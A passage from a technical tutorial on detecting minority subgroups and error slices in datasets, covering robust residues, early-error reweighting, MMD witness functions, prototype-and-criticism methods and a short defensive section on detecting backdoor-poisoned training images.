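For the 980 points, the reweighted MCD leaves a residue of about 98 points, made up of all 80 members of the minority subgroup and nine points from each of the majority's tails. Including the 20 isolated points brings the residue to almost 120. The subgroup is only 8 per cent of the full dataset but about two thirds of this residue, so clustering can find it much more easily there.

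A density method suits this step because it can leave points unclustered. DBSCAN, with a radius of 0.2 and a minimum of 10 points, should return one cluster of about 82 points, 79 of them from the minority subgroup. It should label the tails and isolated points as noise. If the analyst then adds the cluster to the model and refits it, the new residue contains only stray points and tails, and the search can stop.

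With many variables, the analyst should cluster the leftover cases by their original features or embeddings rather than by their scores, because cases at the same distance from the majority may lie in opposite directions, as the two tails do here.

### Using a neural network's early errors

Neural networks can be used similarly because they tend to learn common patterns before rare ones. The first model is a network that has learned mainly the majority's pattern, and the residue is the training cases it still gets wrong.

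In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) studied when this happens. They coloured handwritten digits so that colour matched the digit in nearly every training image. A network trained to recognise the digit relied on colour. It was 50.3 per cent accurate on images where colour and digit were unrelated, compared with 96.4 per cent after training on unbiased data. A network trained on the same kind of images to recognise the colour lost almost no accuracy. The misleading feature did harm only when it was easier to learn than the correct one. In that case, the loss on images that fitted the shortcut fell quickly towards zero, while the loss on the others rose at first and then fell.

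Their method, Learning from Failure, trains two networks at once. The first uses a modified loss that multiplies each case's usual gradient by p^q, where p is the probability it gives the correct label and q is a setting between 0 and 1. This gives cases it already handles well more influence and so strengthens the shortcut. The second network gives each case the weight

W = L₁/(L₁ + L₂)

where L₁ and L₂ are the first and second networks' losses on it. A case that only the first network finds difficult gets a weight near 1. When 99.5 per cent of the training digits had matching colours, this raised accuracy on unbiased images from 35.3 to 63.4 per cent.

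*Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) uses a simpler method. It trains an ordinary network for a limited time, lists the training cases that network misclassifies, and trains a new network on data in which those cases appear several times. If the first network misclassifies 2 per cent of the majority, half of the minority subgroup and all 20 outliers in the running dataset, the list has 18 majority members, 40 minority members and 20 outliers. Including each listed case ten times raises the minority subgroup from 8 to 26 per cent of the training data. It also raises the outliers from 2 to 12 per cent, because a list of errors, like a high loss, doesn't distinguish minority members from outliers.

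*Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2020) proposes a method that divides all the training cases into two sets, called environments. The method looks for a division in which the same output from a first classifier goes with different labels in the two sets. On Waterbirds, one set contained mostly birds on their usual background and the other mostly birds on the opposite one. A second classifier then has to work well on both sets, which discourages it from using the background. Creager and colleagues report an 18 per cent improvement in accuracy on the worst group over standard training. They prove that the division is the best possible if the first classifier relies only on the misleading feature, but they can't guarantee this if that classifier also uses the correct one.

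The table shows the accuracy on the worst group, in per cent, of several methods that Liu and colleagues compared in 2021. MultiNLI is a collection of sentence pairs, and the task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first. Of these methods, only Group DRO uses group labels in training.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
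| Ordinary training | 72.6 | 47.2 | 67.9 | 57.4 |
| CVaR | 75.9 | 64.4 | 68.0 | 60.5 |
| Learning from Failure | 78.0 | 77.2 | 70.2 | 58.8 |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7 | 81.1 | 72.6 | 69.3 |
| Group DRO | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 69.9 |

On average, Just Train Twice closed about 75 per cent of the gap between ordinary training and group DRO, but it closed only 48 per cent on MultiNLI. Liu and colleagues note that on CivilComments, simply balancing the two labels works about as well as group DRO.

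These results are for a training method, and the list of errors describes the subgroup poorly. On Waterbirds, the list included 87.5 per cent of the worst group, but that group made up only 19.1 per cent of the list, and on MultiNLI only 2.2 per cent. The exact cases on the list hardly mattered for training, since replacing each with a random case from the same group lowered Waterbirds accuracy by only 0.7 points. Someone who wants to identify the subgroup would still have to cluster the list or examine it by hand.

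### Stopping time and labelled validation data

The first network has to train for the right length of time. If it stops too early, it makes errors of every kind, and if it trains too long, it also fits the subgroup and the list of errors becomes empty. On Waterbirds, Just Train Twice worked well when the first network trained for 40 to 60 passes through the data, and worse outside that range. Updating the list every ten passes while training the second network gave 77.1 per cent accuracy on the worst group, compared with 88.6 per cent when the updates were 50 passes apart.

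Just Train Twice does not need group labels for its training data, but choosing the stopping time requires a validation set with labelled groups, so someone must already know what the groups are. When Liu and colleagues chose settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7 to 62.5 per cent on Waterbirds and from 81.1 to 40.6 per cent on CelebA. Both results are lower than those of ordinary training in the table, although the settings for ordinary training were chosen using group labels. On Waterbirds, a tenth of the usual validation set, or 119 pictures, was enough, but worst-group accuracy fell to 76.0 per cent with a twentieth.

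*ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) relies even more heavily on these labels. It compares each training case's embedding with the average embeddings of its own class and the other class. It puts the half of the cases that fit their own class least well in one environment and the rest in another, and trains on both. It then refits the network's last layer on validation data, giving every labelled group equal weight, and chooses the version that does best on the worst group. Its worst-group accuracy averaged 87.0 per cent over Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, 3.1 points above the best earlier method with the same access to labels. The earlier figures came from separate publications with their own training procedures, so the comparison isn't controlled.

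A controlled test in the same work suggests that the labelled data matter more than how the environments are found. Before the last layer was refitted, accuracy on the worst group was 78.9 per cent with environments from the network being trained and 69.0 per cent with environments from a separate, fixed network. After refitting, the figures were 90.3 and 90.6 per cent respectively.

ProME does not isolate a small group either. In one test, cases that conflicted with the shortcut made up 68 per cent of the badly fitting half and 1 per cent of the other, so they were about 35 per cent of all the cases, far more than a minority subgroup. In the running dataset, even if all 80 members fell in the badly fitting half, they would be only 16 per cent of its 490 cases.

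### Finding poisoned training examples

The same approach can find small groups that an attacker has planted. In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds training images with a small mark, such as one coloured pixel, and a false label. The trained network behaves normally on images without the mark but gives the attacker's chosen label to images with it. The planted images have similar embeddings in the network, so the procedure can detect them as a group.

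An earlier method, from *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018), looks for these images by scoring each example along the direction in which the embeddings vary most. This works only if the planted group differs from the clean examples along that direction. *SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) first robustly estimates the mean and covariance of the clean examples, then rescales the data so that the clean examples vary equally in every direction.

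A two-dimensional case shows why the rescaling helps. Suppose that 5,000 clean examples have a standard deviation of 10 in the first direction and 1 in the second, and that 125 planted examples lie at (0, 5). The overall variance is about 98 in the first direction and 1.6 in the second. The older method therefore scores examples along the first direction, where the planted ones are at zero and look ordinary. If we rescale using the clean examples' covariance, the variances become about 1.0 and 1.6. The second direction now has more variance, and the planted examples lie five standard deviations out along it.

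The covariance estimate must be robust because an ordinary estimate includes the planted examples. Rescaling with an ordinary estimate makes the variance 1 in both directions, so neither stands out. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) makes the same argument for many dimensions, where the search would then be no more likely to pick the right direction than any other.

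Hayase and colleagues tested SPECTRE on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with 5,000 training images per class. In one attack, 125 planted images were enough to make the network give the attacker's label to 63 per cent of marked test images. The older method removed the backdoor when there were at least 512 planted images, but failed when there were 64 to 256. In that range it deleted clean images instead, which made the attack more effective. SPECTRE removed the backdoor for every number of planted images tested.

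The embeddings had 4,096 dimensions, far too many for a robust covariance estimate from 5,000 images, so SPECTRE first reduces the number of dimensions. Keeping too few may lose the direction that separates the planted images, while keeping too many makes the estimate unreliable. Hayase and colleagues found that the method could fail completely even with 60 dimensions.

SPECTRE also deletes 1.5 times the expected number of planted images, so if that expectation is right, at least a third of the images it deletes are clean. A genuine minority subgroup could have the same statistical signature as a planted group, and deleting it would make the network worse on that subgroup. Someone looking for subgroups should therefore inspect the high-scoring examples before removing any.

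### When the approach fails

The procedure assumes that one group is clearly the majority. *A general trimming approach to robust Cluster Analysis* (2008) notes that, for two equal and well-separated groups, a fit with one centre and heavy trimming may have no unique answer. The fit can even centre on the smaller group, because the MCD selects the most concentrated cases, whichever group they come from. Suppose the tight group around 3.5 had 450 of 1,000 points and the wider group around zero had 550. With h at 500, the MCD would select all 450 points of the tight group and 50 from the wider one, because their variance would be about 0.36, compared with 0.64 for the most concentrated 500 points of the wider group. Before reweighting, a cut-off of 2.24 would then put about 41 per cent of the wider group in the residue and none of the tight group.

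When the data has several majorities, the result depends on how many centres the model has. Suppose two groups of 450 points lie around −4 and 4, and the 80 minority points lie around zero. The mean and median of the whole dataset are both zero, so the minority subgroup would appear to be the most typical part of the data under a model with one centre. Trimmed k-means with two centres and 80 points trimmed would isolate the subgroup. With three centres, the subgroup would have its own centre and wouldn't appear in the residue. An analyst who doesn't know the number of majorities should try several numbers of centres and look at small clusters as well as the residue.

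A flexible classifier can hide the subgroup in the same way, by fitting its training examples as closely as the majority's. Stopping early helps only if the network learns the majority's pattern first, and Nam and colleagues found no such order when the misleading feature was the harder one to learn. Another option is to divide the data into parts and score each part with a model trained on the others. This prevents memorisation from lowering a case's score, but the subgroup will still be missing from the residue if the other parts contain enough similar cases for the model to learn it.

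## Comparing the data with a summary of it

The cases left over after fitting the majority also include the majority's own tails. We can avoid this by comparing the data with a summary, such as cases generated by a fitted model or a short list of typical examples, and looking for where the data are denser than the summary. A majority member at −2.5 fits badly, but a good summary contains a similar proportion of such cases, so the two densities are nearly equal there. Around 3.5, the running dataset has 80 cases that a summary of the majority lacks.

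### Maximum mean discrepancy and the witness function

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is a distance between two distributions, computed from average kernel similarities. Let x and x′ be random cases from the data, and y and y′ random cases from the summary. Then

MMD² = E k(x, x′) − 2 E k(x, y) + E k(y, y′)

The witness function shows where the two differ. At any point t,

w(t) = E k(t, x) − E k(t, y)

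The witness function at a point t is the average similarity of t to the data minus its average similarity to the summary. It is positive where the data are denser than the summary and negative where they are less dense. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can also be defined as the largest difference between a function's average over the data and its average over the summary, among functions of limited size in a set determined by the kernel. The witness function is, up to scale, the function that gives this largest difference.

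Suppose the summary of the running dataset is a perfect picture of the majority, and the kernel is Gaussian with a bandwidth h of 0.5. The average similarity of t to a normal group with mean μ and standard deviation σ is

(h/√(h² + σ²)) · exp(−(t − μ)²/2(h² + σ²))

At 3.5, this gives 0.858 for the minority subgroup and 0.003 for the majority. The subgroup's share is 0.082, so the witness is 0.082 × (0.858 − 0.003) = 0.070. If we add one isolated point at 8.5, the witness there is 1/981, or 0.001, which is about 68 times smaller. At −2.5, in the majority's tail, the witness is −0.003.

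The isolated point's 0.001 comes entirely from its similarity to itself. *Localizing Global Discrepancies* (Dorigo, 2026) removes this term by leaving each case out of its own average. The paper concerns particle physics, where theory predicts the ordinary background well and a new particle would appear as a small excess of similar events. Because an event in that excess may look ordinary, and an extreme event may be unrelated to any excess, Dorigo separates how improbable a case is under the reference, which outlier scores measure, from how much it contributes to the difference between the data and the reference, which the witness measures.

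### Criticising a fitted model

In *Statistical Model Criticism using Kernel Two Sample Tests*, Lloyd and Ghahramani (2015) proposed using the witness to find where a model misrepresents its training data. They generate cases from the fitted model, compare them with the real cases, and inspect the peaks and troughs of the witness. They also compute a p-value, the probability of an MMD at least this large if the model were right.

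Lloyd and Ghahramani tested a normal distribution fitted to Simon Newcomb's 66 measurements of the speed of light, two of which are outliers. The p-value was below 0.001. The outliers had widened the fitted distribution, and the witness showed that it had too little weight in the centre and too much on either side. When they refitted the model without the two outliers, the p-value rose to about 0.5, although the new model explained the outliers very badly. They concluded that the test finds "dense" discrepancies and detects outliers only if the outliers have distorted the fit.

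They also trained a restricted Boltzmann machine, a simple neural network that generates images, on handwritten digits, and the witness showed which digits it generated too often. To check whether the problem was limited to one network, they trained 1,500 of them and took a single image from each. Every p-value was still below 0.001. Since isolated oddities barely affect MMD, the networks must have been making the same mistakes, such as producing a 0 when set to produce a 7. The model over-represented these cases, whereas a neglected subgroup would appear where the witness has the opposite sign.

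### How MMD-critic chooses examples

MMD-critic, the method of Kim and colleagues, uses real examples as the summary. It has four steps:

1. The user chooses a kernel, the number of prototypes and the number of criticisms.
2. The algorithm picks prototypes one at a time. Each time, it adds the case that most increases J(S), defined below.
3. It computes the witness between the whole dataset and the prototypes.
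4. It picks criticisms one at a time, favouring cases where the witness is far from zero and that differ from one another.

For a set S of m prototypes and n cases in all,

J(S) = (2/nm) Σᵢ Σⱼ k(xᵢ, zⱼ) − (1/m²) Σⱼ Σₗ k(zⱼ, zₗ)

where the x are all the cases and the z are the prototypes. The first term is large when the prototypes resemble many cases, and the second subtracts for prototypes that resemble one another. J equals a constant minus MMD², so raising J brings the prototypes closer to the data.

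For the running dataset with a bandwidth of 0.5, the first four prototypes computed from the expected densities are near 0, 1.1, −0.9 and 0.2, all in the majority. The fifth comes from the minority subgroup, but the margin is narrow enough that a random draw could change the order. The table gives the witness at three points for different summaries.

| Summary | Centre of the 80 (3.5) | Middle of the majority (0.2) | Tail of the majority (−1.8) |
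| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perfect picture of the majority | 0.070 | −0.036 | −0.010 |
| First four prototypes | 0.073 | −0.152 | 0.055 |
| First five prototypes | −0.127 | −0.041 | 0.067 |

MMD-critic ranks cases by the absolute value of the witness, which can mislead when there are few prototypes. With four, the largest absolute value is in the middle of the majority, where two prototypes lie close together, so the first "criticism" would be a typical case. With five, the minority subgroup comes first, but only because the summary now over-represents it, with a fifth of the prototypes and 8 per cent of the data. An analyst looking for neglected groups should look only at positive values of the witness. With four prototypes, this puts the subgroup first. With five, it puts the majority's tail first, but the subgroup then appears among the prototypes, so it is worth reading the prototypes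 as well as the criticisms.

Greedy selection has a known guarantee: it reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or 63 per cent, of the best possible J if J starts at zero, never falls when a prototype is added, and gains less from each new prototype as the set grows. Kim and colleagues give sufficient conditions on the kernel. If every case has a similarity of 1 to itself, one of these conditions is that no two different cases have a similarity above

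1/(n³ + 2n² − 2n − 3)

For 980 cases, that is about one in a billion. With a Gaussian kernel, the two closest cases would have to be more than 6.4 bandwidths apart. A kernel that narrow treats every case as unlike every other, so it can't reveal a group. At a bandwidth of 0.5, J falls from 0 to −0.18 when the first prototype is added, so the guarantee doesn't apply to the example. Greedy selection may still work well without the guarantee.

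### Are criticisms just outliers?

A conference reviewer of Kim and colleagues' paper objected that the part of the method that picks criticisms looked like an outlier selection algorithm. The paper did not discuss the connection or compare the method with any outlier detector, and the reviewer thought its baselines could be considered "straw-men". Kim and colleagues' slides list the comparison with outlier methods as future work.

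The paper's examples suggest that criticisms may be either outliers or members of minority subgroups. On handwritten digits, the paper says the criticisms "clearly capture outliers". On photographs of two dog breeds, the criticisms included dogs in costumes, which the paper calls unusual but potentially frequent. Dogs in costumes could well be a minority subgroup, but the paper doesn't count how many there are.

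The running dataset suggests that the answer depends on the diversity term. Criticisms maximise

Σ |w(c)| + log det K

where the sum runs over the chosen criticisms c, and K is the table of their similarities to one another. For two criticisms with similarity k, the second term is log(1 − k²). It is near zero for unrelated cases and strongly negative for similar ones. Two members of the minority subgroup that are 0.1 apart have a similarity of 0.98, so the term is −3.2, while neither can add more than 0.07 to the first term.

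Suppose the prototypes represent the majority perfectly and the 20 isolated points are back in the data. The first criticism is a member of the minority subgroup. Adding a second member would then lower the total, while adding an isolated point would raise it by 0.001. A list of ten criticisms would therefore contain one member of the subgroup, three or four members of the majority, and five or six isolated points. Without the diversity term, nearly all of the first 78 criticisms would be similar points from the subgroup.

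The reviewer's description therefore fits the list better than it fits the witness. A user who sees one subgroup member among several isolated points cannot tell which is which unless the list also gives each case's witness value, here 0.07 for the subgroup member and 0.001 for an isolated point. Multiplying the diversity term by 0.1 would also help, because a second subgroup member would then come before every isolated point.

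Later work has often treated criticisms as outliers anyway. *Case-based Explainability for Random Forest* (Yampolsky, Desai and colleagues, 2024) measures similarity by how often two cases reach the same end point in a forest of decision trees, and it keeps the sign of the witness. But it rates a criticism more highly the farther it is from the nearest training case, so a single corrupted record ranks above any member of a tight subgroup.

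### What the pilot study can show

Kim and colleagues also tested whether criticisms help people understand a dataset. Each question showed six groups of one kind of animal, such as red foxes and kit foxes, and a new picture to assign to one of the groups. Four men each answered 21 questions under four conditions, and the first three questions were for practice.

| What participants saw | Correct answers | Minutes per question |
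| --- | --- | --- |
| Prototypes and criticisms | 87.5% | 1.37 |
| Prototypes only | 75% | 1.04 |
| The same number of random pictures | 55% | 1.31 |
| All the pictures | 56% | 1.86 |

The study can't establish that criticisms help. If the 72 scored answers were spread evenly, each condition had 18. Even if we treat those answers as independent, the 12.5-point gap between the first two conditions has a standard error of about 13 points. The 20-point advantage of prototypes over random pictures is somewhat larger, but the sample is too small to confirm that either. Participants were also slower with criticisms than with prototypes alone.

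Another reviewer pointed out that participants might have done as well with randomly chosen criticisms, which the study didn't test. Participants also had to recognise groups that the researchers had already defined, so the study didn't test whether criticisms help people find unknown subgroups.

### Weighted prototypes and optimal transport

MMD-critic gives every prototype the same weight, so one prototype from the minority subgroup was enough to over-represent it. Gurumoorthy's *ProtoDash* gives each prototype its own non-negative weight and defines criticisms as the prototypes with the lowest weights. *Understanding collections of related datasets using dependent MMD coresets* describes the algorithm as adding the example that would improve the fit fastest, then recalculating all the weights.

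On the running dataset, with the same kernel as before, ProtoDash's first three choices would lie near 0, 1 and −1. The fourth would come from the minority subgroup and receive about 8 per cent of the total weight, almost exactly the subgroup's share of the data. Its weight would be the lowest of the four, which makes it a criticism by ProtoDash's definition. If the user asks for many more prototypes, ProtoDash eventually selects isolated points, and their weights, near 0.001, are then the lowest. The weights are therefore more useful as estimates of group size than as a ranking.

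*SPOT* (Gurumoorthy, Jawanpuria and Mishra, 2021) replaces MMD with optimal transport, which measures the least total effort needed to turn one distribution into another. If the prototypes' weights are free to vary, this reduces to choosing prototypes so that each case is as close as possible to its nearest prototype. A fast version ranks candidates by how many cases are nearest to them. When class sizes were uneven, it chose mainly from the dominant class, so Gurumoorthy and colleagues recommend a slower greedy version.

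Optimal transport is also more sensitive to distant outliers. A Gaussian kernel is close to zero for any two cases several bandwidths apart, so moving an isolated point from 10 to 1,000 hardly changes MMD. Transport effort, however, keeps growing with distance. If the first prototype is near zero and effort is measured by plain distance, placing a second prototype at the centre of the 80 would reduce total effort by about 290 units. Placing it at a single corrupted reading of 1,000 would reduce total effort by more, so the corrupted reading would get a prototype before the 80 did.

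### Comparing two datasets

The summary can also be a second dataset, such as last year's records or another hospital's. Choosing prototypes for each dataset separately and comparing the lists can mislead, because the lists may differ even when the datasets differ only by chance. *Understanding collections of related datasets* describes two sets of 250 photographs drawn at random from the same collection of school yearbooks. When each set was summarised separately, the two summaries had no photograph in common. The paper instead uses one list of examples for both datasets and lets only the weights differ. An example from a group that is present in only one dataset would then have a clear weight in that dataset and almost none in the other.

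In *Comparative Document Summarisation via Classification*, Bista, Mathews and colleagues (2018) look for news articles that are typical of one group and unlike the others. For each group, they choose the articles that minimise the MMD to that group minus a multiple of the MMD to the rest. MMD-critic, which uses only the first term, did much worse at this task. In a crowdsourced test, people classified articles 7 per cent more accurately with summaries from the best version of the new method than with the alternatives.

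A classifier can compare two datasets without a kernel. An analyst labels every case by its source, trains a classifier to predict the label, and checks its accuracy on cases held back from training. If both datasets are the same size and come from the same distribution, accuracy should be near 50 per cent. The best possible classifier reaches only 54 per cent when distinguishing the running dataset from an equally large sample of the majority alone, because the minority makes up 8 per cent of the running dataset. But that classifier would give a case at 3.5 a probability of 0.99 of coming from the running dataset, so scores for individual cases can help find the minority even when accuracy is near 50 per cent.

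Searching for a difference and testing it on the same cases exaggerates the evidence. In *A Witness Two-Sample Test*, Kübler, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2021) learn the witness on one part of the data and use the rest to compare its average in the two samples. They report that the test's power matches or exceeds that of the usual MMD test. In the running example, with 490 held-out cases in each sample and a perfectly learned witness, the averages would differ by 0.0072, almost six times the standard error.

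Other measures of difference have no simple witness formula. For these, Dorigo draws many small batches of cases, computes the measure for each batch, and scores a case by how much the result changes, on average, when the case replaces an ordinary one. For MMD, this gives the same ranking as the witness. On a standard set of simulated particle collisions, scores from a version of the procedure with five million batches of 1,000 events had a correlation of 0.9993 with the witness. This agreement supports the procedure, although the direct formula takes far less computation for MMD.

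### Describing the difference in words

Given a list of high-scoring cases, someone still has to work out what they have in common. Recent methods use language models to propose a description. *Understanding Autonomous Driving Datasets by Describing Differences between Image Subsets* (2026) splits driving images into two sets, for example by country or by whether an accident followed, and generates phrases describing how the objects in the two sets differ. A description counts as correct if it is more true of the first set than of the second.

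That definition is weak for a small subgroup. In the running dataset, "between 2.9 and 4.1" is true of 8.0 per cent of the data and 0.2 per cent of the majority, a gap of 7.8 points. "Greater than 1" is true of 23 per cent of the data and 16 per cent of the majority, a gap of 7 points. Both descriptions are correct and have similar gaps, but most cases that fit the second belong to the majority.

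The same problem occurs with text. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) includes a baseline in which a language model compares pairs of documents, one from each dataset, and then summarises or clusters the differences to find the most common ones. If 8 per cent of one dataset belongs to a minority subgroup, only about eight of 100 random pairs will include a member, and a list of the most common differences may well omit whatever those eight pairs show.

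The analyst can reduce both problems by using the witness first. The 80 cases with the highest witness values become the first set, and the remaining 900 become the second. Nearly all of the first set and almost none of the second now lie between 2.9 and 4.1, while "greater than 1" is still true of 16 per cent of the second, so the precise description has a clear advantage. The analyst can use the same tools to compare a classifier's errors with its successes.

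### Bandwidth, dimension and sample size

The bandwidth determines what the witness can detect. The table repeats the calculation for a member at the centre of the minority subgroup and for the isolated point at 8.5, including each case's similarity to itself.

| Bandwidth | Centre of the 80 | Isolated point | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.0037 | 0.0010 | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.070 | 0.0010 | 68 |
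| 2 | 0.059 | 0.0048 | 12 |
| 10 | 0.0051 | 0.016 | 0.3 |

At a kernel width of 0.01, each case is similar to almost nothing but itself. Leaving out self-similarity lowers the isolated point's score to zero and the subgroup member's to 0.0027, but scores in the middle of the majority vary by about as much because of random clumping. At a width of 10, the kernel barely separates the groups, and the isolated point scores higher than the subgroup because it lies on the same side of the majority but farther out.

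Lloyd and Ghahramani choose the bandwidth that best predicts held-out data. *Generative Models and Model Criticism via Optimized Maximum Mean Discrepancy* (2016) instead chooses the kernel that gives the test the most power to tell the two samples apart. This kernel can have a separate bandwidth for each variable, which also shows which variables differ between the samples. Neither rule is designed specifically for small groups, so trying several bandwidths and seeing which peaks persist is sensible.

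A poor bandwidth does more harm when there are more variables. Suppose the running dataset had 100 variables, each with a standard deviation of 1 for the majority and 0.3 for the minority subgroup, and the centres were still 3.5 apart. At a bandwidth of 0.5, the average similarity between the subgroup's centre and its members would fall from 0.858 to 0.0000002, so a member would score no higher than an isolated point. A bandwidth of 5 would raise the witness at that centre back to 0.059.

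Real data with many variables are rarely so regular, and the density estimates behind the witness become unreliable. Lloyd and Ghahramani therefore reduce the data to a few dimensions first. In one test, they fitted five normal clusters to ten-dimensional data in which one of the five true clusters had heavier tails. After they reduced the data to the two directions of greatest variance, the witness clearly picked out that cluster, and the p-value was 0.05. But a subgroup that differs from the rest only in a low-variance direction would disappear in this step, as the planted images did in the earlier backdoor example.

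Detecting a subgroup that makes up a small share of the data also requires a large sample. As Dorigo notes, MMD² shrinks with the square of the subgroup's share, while the witness shrinks only in proportion to it. The next table shows how many cases the running example would need for MMD² to reach twice the standard deviation of its random variation, with a bandwidth of 0.5 and the majority's distribution known exactly.

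| Subgroup's share | Cases needed | Subgroup members among them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8.2% | 130 | 10 |
| 1% | 8,500 | 85 |
| 0.1% | 850,000 | 850 |

If the analyst has a sample of the majority instead of its exact distribution, each sample needs about twice as many cases. An overall test can therefore miss a subgroup that would be obvious to someone examining the right range of values. Among 1,000 cases with a 1 per cent subgroup, the interval from 2.9 to 4.1 should contain nine or ten members of the subgroup and only about two members of the majority.

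## Searching a classifier's errors for coherent groups

An error slice is a coherent group of inputs on which a classifier's error rate is well above its average. Slice discovery is the automatic search for such groups when nobody knows beforehand which attribute defines them. It requires held-out inputs, their correct labels and the classifier's predictions. The members of each group it returns should resemble one another, and their average loss should exceed the overall average by a chosen threshold.

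These two requirements can conflict. With the earlier error rates of 2 and 50 per cent on the running dataset's two groups, a search based only on loss would return all 58 errors, 40 from the minority subgroup and 18 scattered across the majority. A search based only on resemblance would be ordinary clustering, and all its groups might have average error rates. The main approaches combine the requirements in different ways.

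| Approach | What goes in | What the method computes | What comes out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clustering | Embeddings, labels and predictions | Groups of nearby cases with similar errors | Lists of cases |
| Failure direction | Embeddings, and whether each prediction was right | A boundary between errors and successes | A ranking of cases, sometimes with a caption |
| Attribute search | Table columns or image tags, and losses | The error rate of each combination | Combinations such as "bicycle, at night" |
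| Skewed directions | Numerical columns and losses | Directions in which the data have a long tail with high loss | Badly predicted cases in the tail |
| Hypothesis testing | Written descriptions of possible failures | Whether errors rise as cases fit a description better | Descriptions that pass the test |

### Clustering embeddings and errors

Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, in *No Subclass Left Behind*, proposed GEORGE, which clusters the embeddings of each labelled class separately. This can reveal a small group that clustering the whole dataset would miss. K-means with k = 2 failed to isolate the minority subgroup when it ran on all 980 points. With the labels used earlier, the negative class contains only the 450 majority members below zero and the 80 minority members around 3.5. The gap between them is wide, and k-means with k = 2 separates them correctly when it runs on this class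 alone.

Clustering within a class can still miss small groups. Sohoni and colleagues found that k-means and Gaussian mixtures often missed small clusters even when these were well separated. GEORGE therefore reduces the embeddings to a few dimensions, chooses the number of clusters with the silhouette score, splits the clusters further to find small groups, and discards splits that look spurious. On four image tasks, overall accuracy overstated accuracy on the worst true subclass, and using accuracy on the worst cluster instead closed more than 60 per cent of that gap on average. Retraining with the clusters as groups cut the worst subclass's error rate by 23 per cent on average, compared with 50 per cent when the true subclass labels were available.

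GEORGE forms its clusters mainly from embeddings. Domino, a method from 2022, also uses the classifier's errors. It fits a mixture model to embeddings from CLIP, a network that places images and text in the same space so that a photograph lies near its caption. Domino favours groups whose members have similar wrong predictions, then looks for text close to each group.

In the running dataset, knowing whether the classifier got a case wrong helps show whether the case belongs to the minority subgroup. Suppose a mixture model has the correct shape, share and error rate for both groups. Based on position alone, a case at 2.7 has a 0.25 probability of belonging to the minority subgroup. That probability rises to 0.89 if the classifier got the case wrong and falls to 0.14 if it got the case right.

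If errors are given too much weight, the supposed subgroup becomes little more than a list of errors. If we raise the probabilities of right and wrong answers to the power of 10 in the same calculation, every correctly classified member of the minority subgroup moves to the majority, even one at 3.5, and a misclassified majority member at 2 moves to the minority.

Another option is to cluster errors by their influence embeddings. The influence of a training case on a test case is the estimated change in the test case's loss if the training case were given slightly more weight in training. A case's influence embedding is a list of numbers computed from the gradient of its loss and rescaled so that the dot product of two cases' embeddings gives the influence of one on the other. Errors with similar embeddings are affected by the same training cases, so they may have a common cause in the training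 data. Like GRASP, which clusters gradients directly, this method depends on how the classifier represents the cases.

d’Eon, d’Eon and colleagues (2022), in *The Spotlight*, avoid dividing up the whole dataset. Their method looks for one region of the embedding space where the average loss is high. A case at x gets the weight

k = max(1 − τ‖x − μ‖², 0)

where μ is the centre of the region and a larger τ makes the region smaller. The search chooses μ and τ to maximise the weighted average loss, subject to a minimum total weight S. To find another region, it lowers the losses of the cases it has already covered and runs again.

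The minimum weight stops an isolated error from forming its own region, but the error can still distort the result. Suppose the loss is 0.02 on the majority and 0.69 on the minority subgroup, with S = 20. A region centred at 3.5 then has an average loss of 0.69. If there is also a mislabelled point at 8.5 with a loss of 3.91, a region centred on that point has to widen until it includes part of the subgroup, but its average loss is 0.85, so the search would select it instead.

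The user has to choose S. In tests by d'Eon and colleagues, regions with about 0.1 per cent of the data were too small to have a recognisable theme, and regions with about 10 per cent included too many cases with low loss. They chose 2 per cent for images and 5 per cent for other data. On a face dataset, the first five regions contained mostly faces in profile, young children, shadowed or partly hidden faces, black faces in poor light, and Asian faces, respectively. Each region took less than a minute to find. Unlike GEORGE, the method can find a problem that affects several classes at once.

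### Finding the direction of failure

A linear classifier can learn to predict where another classifier goes wrong. Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022), in *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, use a linear support vector machine, which finds a flat boundary between two sets of points. Their method has four steps:

1. Run the original classifier on held-out images and record which predictions are right.
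2. Compute a CLIP embedding for every image.
3. For each class, fit a boundary between the correctly and incorrectly classified images. The failure direction is at right angles to it.
4. Rank images by how far they lie on the error side. Rank candidate captions by how closely the details they add to a generic caption match the failure direction.

If the boundary also predicts errors on images that weren't used to fit it, the classifier's mistakes have a consistent pattern. Jain and colleagues tested this with a classifier that predicted age from celebrity photographs. In the training set, most old people were men and most young people were women. Old women and young men made up 33 per cent of the dataset but 89 per cent of the images the method flagged as likely errors.

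They also tested it on rare subclasses. In each of the 20 broad classes of CIFAR-100, they removed many training images of one subclass, such as beavers among aquatic mammals. The highest-ranked error caption named the reduced subclass in 80 per cent of the classes, and one of the top two did so in 95 per cent. But the only candidate captions were the names of the class's five subclasses, so picking captions at random would have given 20 and 40 per cent respectively. Naming an unknown group is harder, because someone has to supply a caption that describes it.

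The ranking also helped choose extra training data. Adding the images ranked most likely to be misclassified raised accuracy on the reduced subclasses more than adding random images or those on which the original classifier was least confident. Overall accuracy stayed about the same.

On chest X-rays without fluid around the lungs, the flagged images suggested a possible cause of error. X-rays taken from front to back, often because the patient was too ill to stand, made up 38 per cent of all the X-rays without fluid, 55 per cent of the errors and 60 per cent of the flagged images. The overall error rate was 12.6 per cent, which implies a rate of about 18 per cent on front-to-back images and 9 per cent on the others. The front-to-back group is too large to be a minority subgroup, but its error rate is about twice that of the other images.

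Using only one direction per class strongly restricts which groups the method can find. Suppose the well-classified cases in a class lie around zero, and the classifier fails on two small groups at −3.5 and 3.5. No single threshold separates both groups from the cases between them, so the method will find at most one. Jain and colleagues leave the problem of separating several failures within a class to future work.

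### Searching combinations of attributes

When the data already have meaningful columns, such as age band and hospital, a program can check combinations of their values directly. SliceLine, published in 2021, scores a combination that contains m of n cases as

α(slice error/average error − 1) − (1 − α)(n/m − 1)
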